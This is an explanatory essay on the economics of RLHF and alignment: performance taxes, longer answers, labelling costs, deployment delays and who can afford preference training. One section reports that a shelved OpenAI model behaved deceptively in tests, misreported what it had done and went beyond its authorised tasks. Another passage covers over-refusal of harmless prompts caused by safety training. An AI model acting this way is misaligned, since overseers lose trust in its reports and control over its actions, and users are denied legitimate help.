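The loss varies a lot between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests an adapter that lets a developer adjust the strength of alignment. Raising the setting from 0 to 2 lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57.0% to 54.7%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, nearly doubling its error rate. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which describes Llama's result better than Qwen's. Both models became more truthful, gaining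 five to seven points on TruthfulQA.

RLHF can also harm calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which found that RLHF could reduce calibration and lowered exam scores unless the developer worked to prevent it. In the paper's own experiments, however, reasoning models did better than their base models on one kind of task, recalling structured knowledge.

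Another loss is variety. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier work showing that RLHF significantly reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which explains why:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

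Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and labellers would choose the first 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal model would be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to give the first answer as the second, so it would give the first 99.3% of the time. Real training moves the model in this direction but stops short of the ideal. The loss of variety matters most to people who want many different ideas, such as customers who use a model for brainstorming.

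Safety training can also cause wrongful refusals. According to the same survey, a small amount of safety data improves refusals of dangerous requests with little loss on standard tests, but too much makes models refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A refusal uses few tokens, so it adds little to the computing bill, but the customer pays for it and gets nothing useful. Safeguards outside the model can have the same effect. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI monitors its deployed models for unauthorised actions, and that the company says these checks can also pause legitimate work.

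Alignment training doesn't always make a model less useful. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of compute on only standard data, this model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour, and significantly worse on three. When the researchers left health and science out of the added conversations, the model still improved on tests of medical and mental-health advice.

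This is encouraging because the new data replaced old data and the run took no extra compute. But the developer made the comparison itself, and the method is quite different from classic RLHF. A language model generated the conversations, and each came with written criteria for a good response.

### Converting lost ability into computing

A five-point drop in a test score is hard to compare with the cost of human labels. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests measuring how much extra compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's performance. One way to use that compute is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model or an automatic check picks the best.

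If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, for which he gives a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. That is slightly too high, because the model would have written one answer to those tasks anyway:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

Compute use rises by 30%. In general, the tax is the share of tasks affected times the number of extra answers per task, here 10% × 3. The example assumes that the developer can tell which tasks need more attempts. If it can't, it has to run best-of-4 on every task, and the tax is 300%.

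The Qwen2.5 result allows a rough estimate of the tax. Suppose an automatic check catches wrong answers, and a second attempt succeeds 65.5% of the time, the same rate as the first. The developer then has to retry about 26 of every 100 problems to bring accuracy from 65.5% back to 82.2%, a tax of 26%. The true figure would be higher, because problems that a model fails once tend to be harder than average.

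The measure works less well without a reliable check. A reward model that gives higher scores to the wrong kind of translation will keep selecting it, however many translations the model generates. If the aligned model never produces the right answer, more sampling won't recover the lost performance.

Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's API. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more popular, although he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

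For a popular model, a small performance tax can cost the developer more than all the labels. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. An extra 1% would be $24 million, three times the central estimate of what Llama 2's comparisons cost. The tax also grows with use, whereas the developer pays for a set of labels once.

A much higher tax could be acceptable where no rival competes for the same customers. Leike's example is a developer that uses AI to do the alignment research for its next model. If that research would take 1% of the new model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would raise that figure to only 11%.

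### Longer answers

RLHF can also make a model's answers more expensive without making them better, because reinforcement learning amplifies any bias towards long answers that the reward model has learned from labellers. If labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, its reward will be 0.2 higher. With InstructGPT's β, a fully optimised model would then give the longer answer more than 99.9% of the time.

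Lee and colleagues corrected their results for answer length. For summaries, the correction lowered the win rate against the supervised model from 73% to 61% for the model trained on human labels, and from 71% to 59% for the one trained on AI labels. Length therefore accounted for more than half of each model's lead over an even split. In helpful dialogue, the correction took away only two or three points, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

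This correction changes the score but doesn't shorten the answers. To shorten them, a developer has to change the reward, for example by subtracting a small amount for every token. If 100 extra tokens raise the score by 0.2 points without improving the answer, a penalty of 0.002 per token cancels the gain. If the penalty is too large, the model will leave out things users need. A developer can also instruct labellers not to favour unnecessary length. In its instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers that a helpful answer should not be overly long or repeat information from the question.

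InstructGPT still produced some long answers despite the instructions. When it was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its output said the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several factors and possible outcomes. OpenAI's researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode.

The cost of writing an answer rises roughly in proportion to its length, so going from 200 tokens to 300 adds about 50%. Adding 100 unnecessary tokens to each of a billion answers costs $1 million at GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, and $4 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40. Customers who pay by the token bear this cost, so a developer has less reason to shorten answers for them than for subscribers who pay a flat fee.

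OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal test of professional work and scored 6.2 points higher. On Artificial Analysis' index, the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. OpenAI's 20% price cut alone would have lowered it to $4.99, and most of the remaining drop probably came from shorter outputs and a larger discount on repeated input. Much of a modern model's output is reasoning and code, so these savings don't show how far OpenAI has corrected a bias towards long answers.

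### Time to deployment

RLHF takes time because most of its steps depend on earlier ones and need several attempts. Leike says the process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but that the company could later produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

Those six months can be worth more than the entire cost of development. If a new model would earn $10 million a month, launching it six months sooner brings in $60 million, about six times the upper estimate for developing InstructGPT. A developer can also lose its lead during a delay. Mynavi News reports that in the weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests, as did Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index.

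Much of the work has to be repeated for each release, since a new model needs fresh comparisons, another round of reinforcement learning and new tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, a developer whose process took three months would be working on about three releases at once.

Leike doesn't expect the process to keep getting faster. As models take on tasks that people struggle to judge, developers will need AI systems to help with evaluation, and the tools for that were still in development when he wrote.

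### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back.

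Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do something unsafe or unauthorised. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, so limiting persistence could itself lower performance.

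OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned an October launch, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the intended date.

The cost of the delay is not public. As an illustration, if the upgrade would have brought in an extra $100 million a month, the delay cost roughly $55 million to $155 million in revenue. The real loss could have been much smaller, because customers could still pay for GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

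It is also hard to say how much of the wait alignment caused. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident involving a different model, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra also brought lower prices and better results, and OpenAI might have spent the same weeks on some of these improvements anyway. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed GPT-6 Astra's release the same year to add safety testing, in that case because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

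## Which developers can afford it

OpenAI can absorb a delay of a few weeks or a labelling bill of several million dollars. A small developer often can't, because much of the cost of RLHF doesn't depend on the model's size.

### One budget, three models

Most of InstructGPT's development cost didn't depend on the model's size, as Leike says in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A labeller needs about as long to compare two answers from a small model as two from a large one, and the software for collecting comparisons is no quicker to write for a small model. Computing is the main cost that grows with the model's size.

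Suppose a developer runs its own modest RLHF programme. It spends $500,000 on a contract for comparisons, $1.6 million on four staff for a year ($400,000 each, including overheads), and $400,000 on evaluation. The total is $2.5 million, the same as Leike's lower guess for InstructGPT at the central estimate. The table adds computing at 2% of the cost of building the model.

| Cost of the model before RLHF | Fixed costs | Computing | RLHF total | RLHF ÷ model |
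|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.5 million | $20,000 | $2.52 million | 252% |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million | 7% |
| $1 billion | $2.5 million | $20 million | $22.5 million | 2.3% |

Compute is less than 1% of the RLHF cost for the $1 million model and 89% for the $1 billion model, so cheaper chips would hardly help the small developer.

The small developer saves far more by copying a published recipe than by buying cheaper labels. Replacing the $500,000 contract with $10,000 of AI feedback cuts its total by only 19%, to $2.03 million, because it still has to pay its staff. If one engineer can follow a published recipe in three months, and automatic tests cost $20,000, the whole programme costs about $150,000, or 15% of the model's cost.

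A large developer can also spread the fixed cost over more models and customers. $2.5 million works out to 25 cents per answer over 10 million answers, but a quarter of a cent per answer over a billion.

The difference should widen as models get more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a fixed expense would fall to about a fourteenth of its original share of the training cost in three years. But large developers have used their growing budgets to do more post-training, as Meta did with Llama, so small developers fall further behind in how much they can do even if post-training's share of the cost stays level.

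### Frontier companies

Leading AI labs each seem to spend between a few hundred million dollars and $1 billion a year on data annotation. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts the figure at roughly $1 billion per lab, which looks high compared with other figures. OpenAI's own forecast for acquiring training data peaked at $500 million a year. If five labs had each spent $1 billion in 2025, the total would have been $5 billion, but Mercor's revenue that year was only about $361 million.

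This money pays for experts, rubrics and environments, and sometimes for keeping competitors from using them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American labs may pay up to four or five times more for an exclusive product. At that premium, the $200,000 environment in the earlier example would cost $800,000 to $1 million. Even then, the vendor's staff can use what they learned from their mistakes when they build something similar for another customer.

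Frontier companies also use AI feedback, but money isn't their main constraint here. In the post announcing Tülu 3, Lambert says closed labs rely heavily on their own models' answers, partly because GPT-4's terms of service forbid them to train on its outputs.

### Well-funded open-weight laboratories

An open-weight lab publishes its models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run and adapt them. Several of the largest such labs are Chinese, and their spending on American human data has become a political issue.

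Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, the Bosnian edition's summary of Anna Tong's investigation, names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers. The buyers include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance.

The $500 million is a second-hand estimate. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk adds that the executives were estimating the size of the market. The figure covers all data labelling, so the RLHF portion is smaller. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) repeats the figure from an advocacy group's report, which took it from Forbes, so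 this is not independent confirmation.

Known sales by individual vendors account for only part of the estimated $500 million. Townhall reports that AfterQuery has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese labs, and that Chinese customers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. If Mercor earned $400 million of its $614 million half-year revenue in that quarter, its Chinese sales were running at $32 million a year. Together that is $82 million, about a sixth of the estimate. For the estimate to be right, Surge, Turing and others would have had to sell the remaining $418 million. If Surge had sold all of it, China would have provided about a third of Surge's estimated $1.2 billion revenue. Sales on that scale are possible, but the known figures don't establish them.

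If the $500 million figure is right, it averages $83 million per lab, ten times the central estimate for the cost of Llama 2's comparisons. That average is probably still well below what the largest American companies spend.

Much of this money goes to ready-made datasets and environments that vendors also sell to other labs. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs have bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic, because another lab's purchase is a sign that the data works. This saves compute as well as money, since a faulty environment wastes every rollout the model makes in it. In one study ChinaTalk cites, rollouts took more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning. Generating them also requires high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chips lack.

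A second copy costs the vendor almost nothing to supply. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its revenue from Chinese customers.

These labs can get other training data by copying a stronger model, which ChinaTalk describes as much cheaper than reinforcement learning. They mostly go without exclusive data, and when they buy data that American labs have already tested, they get it later than those labs did.

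Chinese developers could also lose access. The group behind the report in Townhall wants Washington to restrict sales to them. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, while Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers.

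### Academic and non-profit groups

Lambert writes in *Tülu 3* that open research groups couldn't afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. For a long time they trained mostly on one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which had only 60,000 samples.

They also lacked know-how. The paper that introduced DPO appeared in May 2023, but no influential model used the method until late that year, after researchers had found that it needed a lower learning rate. A group at a large company might have found this sooner by running more trials.

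The Allen Institute for AI got around the cost of labels in Tülu 3 by using AI feedback. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes the preference training for the 8-billion-parameter version:

1. The team assembled 271,000 varied prompts.
2. Many models, some with 70 billion parameters, answered them.
3. GPT-4o scored the answers.
4. The team paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one.
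5. The model trained on these pairs with DPO.

Scoring with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt. One human comparison per prompt, at $4.69 each, would have cost $1.27 million and could have more than doubled the cost of the project. The team then added reinforcement learning with automatic checks for mathematics and precise instructions.

Lambert says Tülu 3 surpassed Meta's post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. By his rough figures, Meta's post-training cost about 50 times as much as Tülu 3's, but that doesn't make the institute 50 times more efficient, because its team started from models that Meta had pretrained, could aim at results Meta had already published, and used a judge that OpenAI had paid to develop. The comparison also comes from the project's own team.

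*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes a way to create preference pairs without the expensive judge. One small model generates all the preferred answers and an even smaller model generates the rejected ones. The answers don't need to be scored, because the larger model's are usually better. The paper reports that training on such pairs can bring strong gains even when neither answer is very good, because the model being trained learns from the difference between them.

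The institute also paid for pretraining in its later Olmo 3 project. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

At the same rate, nine days of the whole cluster cost $442,000, or 16% of the total. Each day cost about $49,000 whether or not the chips were doing useful work. Trying out learning rates for DPO needed only 18 hours of computing, with 64 chips per job, but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to similar problems. A group with a single cluster can lose more money to a crash than it spends on computing for an entire stage of training.

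The $2.75 million doesn't include salaries or earlier experiments. Groups like this can afford AI judges, automatic checks and a limited number of full-scale runs. They usually go without fresh human comparisons of their own model's answers, and without paid evaluators to check whether people like the model as much as its benchmark scores suggest.

### Firms that adapt an open model

A firm that only wants to improve an existing model at one task can spend very little on computing. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) trained low-rank adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a chip that rents for $1.75 an hour.

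| Expense for 10,000 examples | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing | $1.75 |
| AI labels | $10–100 |
| Human labels | $5,000–10,000 |

The paper gives the computing cost as $0.00001 per example, but its own figures work out to $0.000175. Even at the higher figure, labels cost far more than computing. The label prices are for simple annotation, so the gap would be larger for expert work.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) shows that a firm can produce preference data cheaply without a commercial AI service. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project generated conversations, and the open model Qwen-3-32B chose the better answers. Each pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries. At those rates, 100,000 pairs would cost between $1,020 and $1,940, compared with $469,000 for the human comparisons in the earlier example. The synthetic figures leave out engineers' time, which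 would probably be a firm's largest expense.

The same study also used an AI judge to test the trained models on 2,048 held-out samples. A firm that copied the whole procedure would have no direct evidence of what its customers thought.

Specialised professional work costs much more. EconoTimes reports that Mercor says its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to post-train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model. Mercor says the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a separate test rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, though the company was measuring the value of its own product. Mercor didn't give a price, but one fully recorded work task can sell for $1,400 in China, and at that price the set would cost about $2.7 million.

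Some firms pay for such work. 茄子 reports that Mercor's fundraising documents list the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers, and that Mercor expects start-ups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028. A company raising money has an incentive to make optimistic forecasts.

Firms that adapt an open model have no say in how the original developer trained it. They inherit its refusals and habits unless they train them away, and they depend on others to keep releasing good models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American start-ups warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business. They have an interest in saying so, but they do depend on these models. Some of the human data that American vendors sell to China therefore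 probably reaches American start-ups free in the models they download.

### Vendors, contracts and expertise

A developer with enough money may still struggle to buy good labels, because vendors put large and famous customers first. A newcomer's $500,000 contract would be 0.025% of the vendor Mercor's annualized revenue as of June 2026.

Small groups could save a great deal if contracts let them share the comparisons they buy. Ten universities that wanted to train the same open model could split a $500,000 contract and pay $50,000 each, and the comparisons would be close to on-policy for all of them. But contracts usually ban releasing the data, so each university would have to buy its own or negotiate an exception.

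Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can download the models, but they can't see which instructions the labellers followed or which batches the developer threw away. A new team has to learn this from its own mistakes and pay the full cost of them.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets fill part of the gap. Lambert describes them as the largest recent human preference datasets that developers have released for models. HelpSteer2-Preference supplements ratings of individual answers with comparisons between answers, and HelpSteer3-Preference covers a range of tasks and languages. A small group can use them to train a reward model without hiring labellers. However, NVIDIA's annotators judged other models' answers according to NVIDIA's priorities, so the data becomes less useful the more a group's model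 or aims differ from these. *Human or Synthetic?* used HelpSteer3 as one of its three sources of human data. The other two were Reddit posts and OpenAI's old summarization data, neither of which is a good substitute for current comparisons of chatbot answers.

Expertise is scarce at the vendors too. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that Mercor tried to recruit employees of its rival micro1 with signing bonuses of $500,000, $1 million and in some cases $2 million. The smallest bonus would pay for a small data contract. Buyers need people with similar skills, and Lambert thinks few organisations have the staff and experience to make full use of human preference data. A university department with one engineer would still lack them even if the dataset were free.

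### Languages other than English

Preference data is much scarcer in languages other than English, and almost all of InstructGPT's was in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues, 2024) notes that models that excel in English perform unevenly in other languages.

Each language adds a fixed cost because it needs labellers who speak it, translated guidelines and separate tests. Collecting 100,000 comparisons in each of 20 languages would cost $9.4 million at $4.69 per comparison. A company that earns most of its money from English speakers has little commercial reason to pay this, and a small developer couldn't afford it.

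AI feedback lowers the total cost but doesn't remove the fixed cost. At 5.7 cents each, the two million AI labels would cost $114,000. The developer might also need 3,500 human comparisons per language, the number Lee and colleagues used for each task, to check that the AI labels match the judgments of its speakers. These comparisons would cost about $328,000, nearly three times as much as the AI labels. The check is most important in languages with little training data, where the AI judge may make more mistakes.

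Computing can also cost more for languages other than English. Zhu and colleagues report that the multilingual model BLOOM used a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, while single-language models of the time typically had about 32,000. A smaller vocabulary designed around English breaks other languages into more tokens. If an answer takes twice as many tokens, generating and judging it costs roughly twice as much.

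*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a national model. With H100 chips, the total is about $13.9 million if training has to finish in 90 days and $8.4 million if it can take 150, because the slower schedule needs fewer chips. Electricity is about 1% of either figure. The $2.5 million RLHF programme from the earlier example would add 18% to the cost of the 90-day schedule and 30% to that of the 150-day one.

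A government may be able to afford that, and it would own the chips afterwards. Brazil and Mexico can also recruit labellers from very large populations of Portuguese and Spanish speakers. Developers working in a language with a few million speakers would need much the same guidelines, software and tests, but would have fewer potential labellers and a smaller budget.

### Wider access or more concentration

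The recipes above suggest that cheap methods have spread preference training to many more developers. A group can now get 271,000 scored prompts for $10,000, or 100,000 pairs for under $2,000, and train on them with published code. Developers who do this training can also help others do it. *Human or Synthetic?*, for example, generated its data with a model that the Tülu 3 team had given away.

There is also good evidence that the best human data is concentrating in a few companies. Frontier labs pay four or five times more for exclusive environments, which they would have no reason to do if they thought AI feedback was just as good. Foundation-model companies are by far Mercor's largest source of revenue, so its experts probably spend most of their time working for them.

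This advantage may not last long for any particular dataset. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that after the Mercor breach of March 2026, somebody allegedly offered the stolen files for $1 million. That is less than Mercor pays the contractors who make its data in a day, which is more than $1.5 million. It isn't clear how much training data the files contained. Legal resale also shortens the advantage, because vendors want to sell each product widely before it loses its value.

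However, data this expensive spreads mainly to other rich laboratories. A Chinese company with a budget of tens of millions of dollars can buy last year's environments. A university usually benefits only indirectly, by downloading a model that someone else trained on those environments or by paying to use such a model to judge answers.

Cheap methods make it much easier to bring a model up to a standard that a richer developer has already reached. They help less when a group wants to set its own standard, because people still have to check whether an AI judge applies it correctly. Using an open model such as Qwen as the judge makes developers less dependent on OpenAI's prices and terms, but a large company still had to train that model.

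The concentration also limits what independent researchers can study. They can afford to compare DPO with other algorithms on public data, but they would need to buy a million new human comparisons to find out whether these still improve a model more than AI feedback does. Buying as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost $6.7 million at $4.69 each, more than twice the computing bill for Olmo 3.

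## Whether cheap RLHF means cheap alignment

A small group can now train a model on preferences for a few thousand dollars, and OpenAI's whole InstructGPT programme probably cost far less than GPT-3. This money pays for alignment in a modest sense, where a model gives answers that a group of labellers likes. Many researchers want something harder, a system that people can trust with work they can't check themselves. That could become very expensive even if the modest kind of alignment stays cheap.

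### An alignment tax below zero

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that aligning a model can make it more capable, in which case the tax is negative. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is safer and far more useful than the pretrained model it was built on, and the leading labs use RLHF because they couldn't compete without it, whether or not they worry about AI risk.

Suppose RLHF costs a company $10 million and brings in $30 million of extra revenue. The company would pay for it even without regulation or concern for safety, and the alignment tax would be minus $20 million. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that for most uses the performance tax has been well below zero if usability is included, because pretrained models are so hard to work with.

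The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but weakened some abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. But the largest InstructGPT model got worse on translation and reading tests, so size doesn't guarantee a gain. Whether the alignment tax is negative depends on how the developer trains the model and what they measure.

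One commenter on the essay objects that RLHF labellers reward answers both for being helpful and for being harmless, and expects that a model trained only to be helpful would be at least as capable. The essay's authors reply that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, and that this difference goes far beyond refusals. They and the commenter can both be right. If helpfulness training brings in $35 million and refusals lose $5 million, the combination earns $30 million, but a company interested only in revenue would drop the refusals.

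Another commenter would count the revenue a company gives up by not spending the money elsewhere. If spending the same $10 million on coding ability would bring in $50 million, a company that chooses RLHF gives up $20 million, which the commenter would call a positive tax. The authors answer that some alignment methods may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain abilities. OpenAI's 2022 results support this for instruction following, which developers had barely tried to improve at the time.

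### Safety that customers don't pay for

Companies' spending on RLHF is good evidence that customers want useful products, but weak evidence that companies will pay for protection customers never notice. Suppose a $2 million test would prevent an accident with an expected cost of $1 million to the developer and $50 million to everyone else. The test is well worth its price overall, but the developer would lose $1 million by running it. The same developer might spend $20 million on RLHF that attracts customers.

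Leike thinks companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant alignment tax unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes two responses, which it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One is to find ways to pay the tax, for example by helping companies coordinate, and the other is to reduce it. Cheaper RLHF reduces part of the tax but gives companies no new reason to pay the rest.

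Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He thinks risk is "very elastic to how much people try". On this view, alignment has no single price, because the remaining risk depends on how much people spend.

The negative tax may also not last. A third commenter on the essay notes that alignment research can make AI more useful on average even if a safe system powerful enough to transform society remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors accept this, but claim that methods that improve both safety and ability are worth looking for, and RLHF shows only that one such method exists for current models.

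### Whether RLHF research sped up commercial AI

If RLHF makes AI more profitable, it may also attract investment and leave less time to solve the harder problems. No developer's budget accounts for that lost time. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

He argues mainly that researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. More ambitious proposals also build on RLHF. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide, and developers still need a way to train the systems on the judge's decisions.

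Christiano answers several objections:

| Objection | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| RLHF makes AI more profitable and brings dangerous systems closer. | Safety researchers contribute little of the field's total progress, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. |
| RLHF hides problems that would otherwise force developers to find deeper solutions. | Developers would hide most of the same problems with cruder fixes. Researchers can still study models without RLHF. |
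| Imitating people, or prompting a pretrained model, is safer. | This is probably false for models of equal usefulness, though he is uncertain. |
| Training on human judgments can't work for powerful systems, so RLHF was not a useful first step. | Almost all the arguments apply only above human level, and it isn't clear how far above. |

He also thinks holding back RLHF would make later progress faster and more abrupt. He would rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer that starts out spending little can increase its spending very quickly.

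The critics focused on the first objection. One of them estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because few people had realised how good language models already were. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

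Two OpenAI models offered a partial test. One, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest improvements. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF, and called its behaviour "economically unviable". Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Neither case is conclusive, because the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways and the account of Sydney's training was a guess.

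The two sides came closer to agreeing when they compared the $10 billion with total investment. The critic put AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so ChatGPT would have added 2 to 5%. Christiano found that plausible. He guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. If half of that effect came from RLHF, then RLHF brought it forward by between a few days and two months.

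Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Someone replied that doing something sooner has its own effects, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

The critics' objection and the negative-tax argument both depend on how profitable RLHF is. If it is very profitable, companies will fund it on their own, but it will also attract investment to AI. If Christiano is right that it had little effect on revenue in early 2023, it did less to speed up AI, but it is also a weaker example of alignment that pays for itself. Christiano also warns against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

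### Why judging work gets more expensive

Comparisons have been affordable partly because labellers could judge a short answer in a few minutes. In Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that RLHF "just won't scale" because it assumes that people understand in detail what a system is doing.

Even when people can understand the work, judging it may take much longer. The table uses the earlier price formula, with 50% overhead and 80% of comparisons usable.

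| What people compare | Time and pay | Price per usable comparison | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 5 minutes at $30 an hour | $4.69 | $469,000 |
| Two expert reports | 1 hour at $100 an hour | $187.50 | $18.8 million |
| Two long projects | 8 hours at $100 an hour | $1,500 | $150 million |

The times are illustrative. At the last price, $469,000 would buy about 313 comparisons of long projects, compared with 100,000 comparisons of short answers.

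More detailed feedback also takes more labour. Leike describes OpenAI research in which people judged every step of a mathematical solution, which taught the model more effectively than rewarding only correct final answers. If a solution has 20 steps and each takes 30 seconds to check, the labeller spends ten minutes on it. Checking only the final answer takes almost no labour, because a program can compare it with a known one.

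Extra labels don't help when a wrong answer looks right to most people. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one. A single label is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and the majority of five is right 32% of the time. The developer pays five times as much for a less accurate label, and reinforcement learning then makes the convincing wrong answer more likely.

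Crowdworkers made this kind of mistake when they overrated the models that Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had trained to imitate ChatGPT. The researchers could catch it because their tests of facts and programming had known answers. A developer can't check its labellers this way when nobody knows the right answer.

### Helping people judge

Developers can use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, an approach called scalable oversight. In the Skywork experiment, annotators improved the reward model about eight times as much when they had search engines and AI assistants as when they worked unaided.

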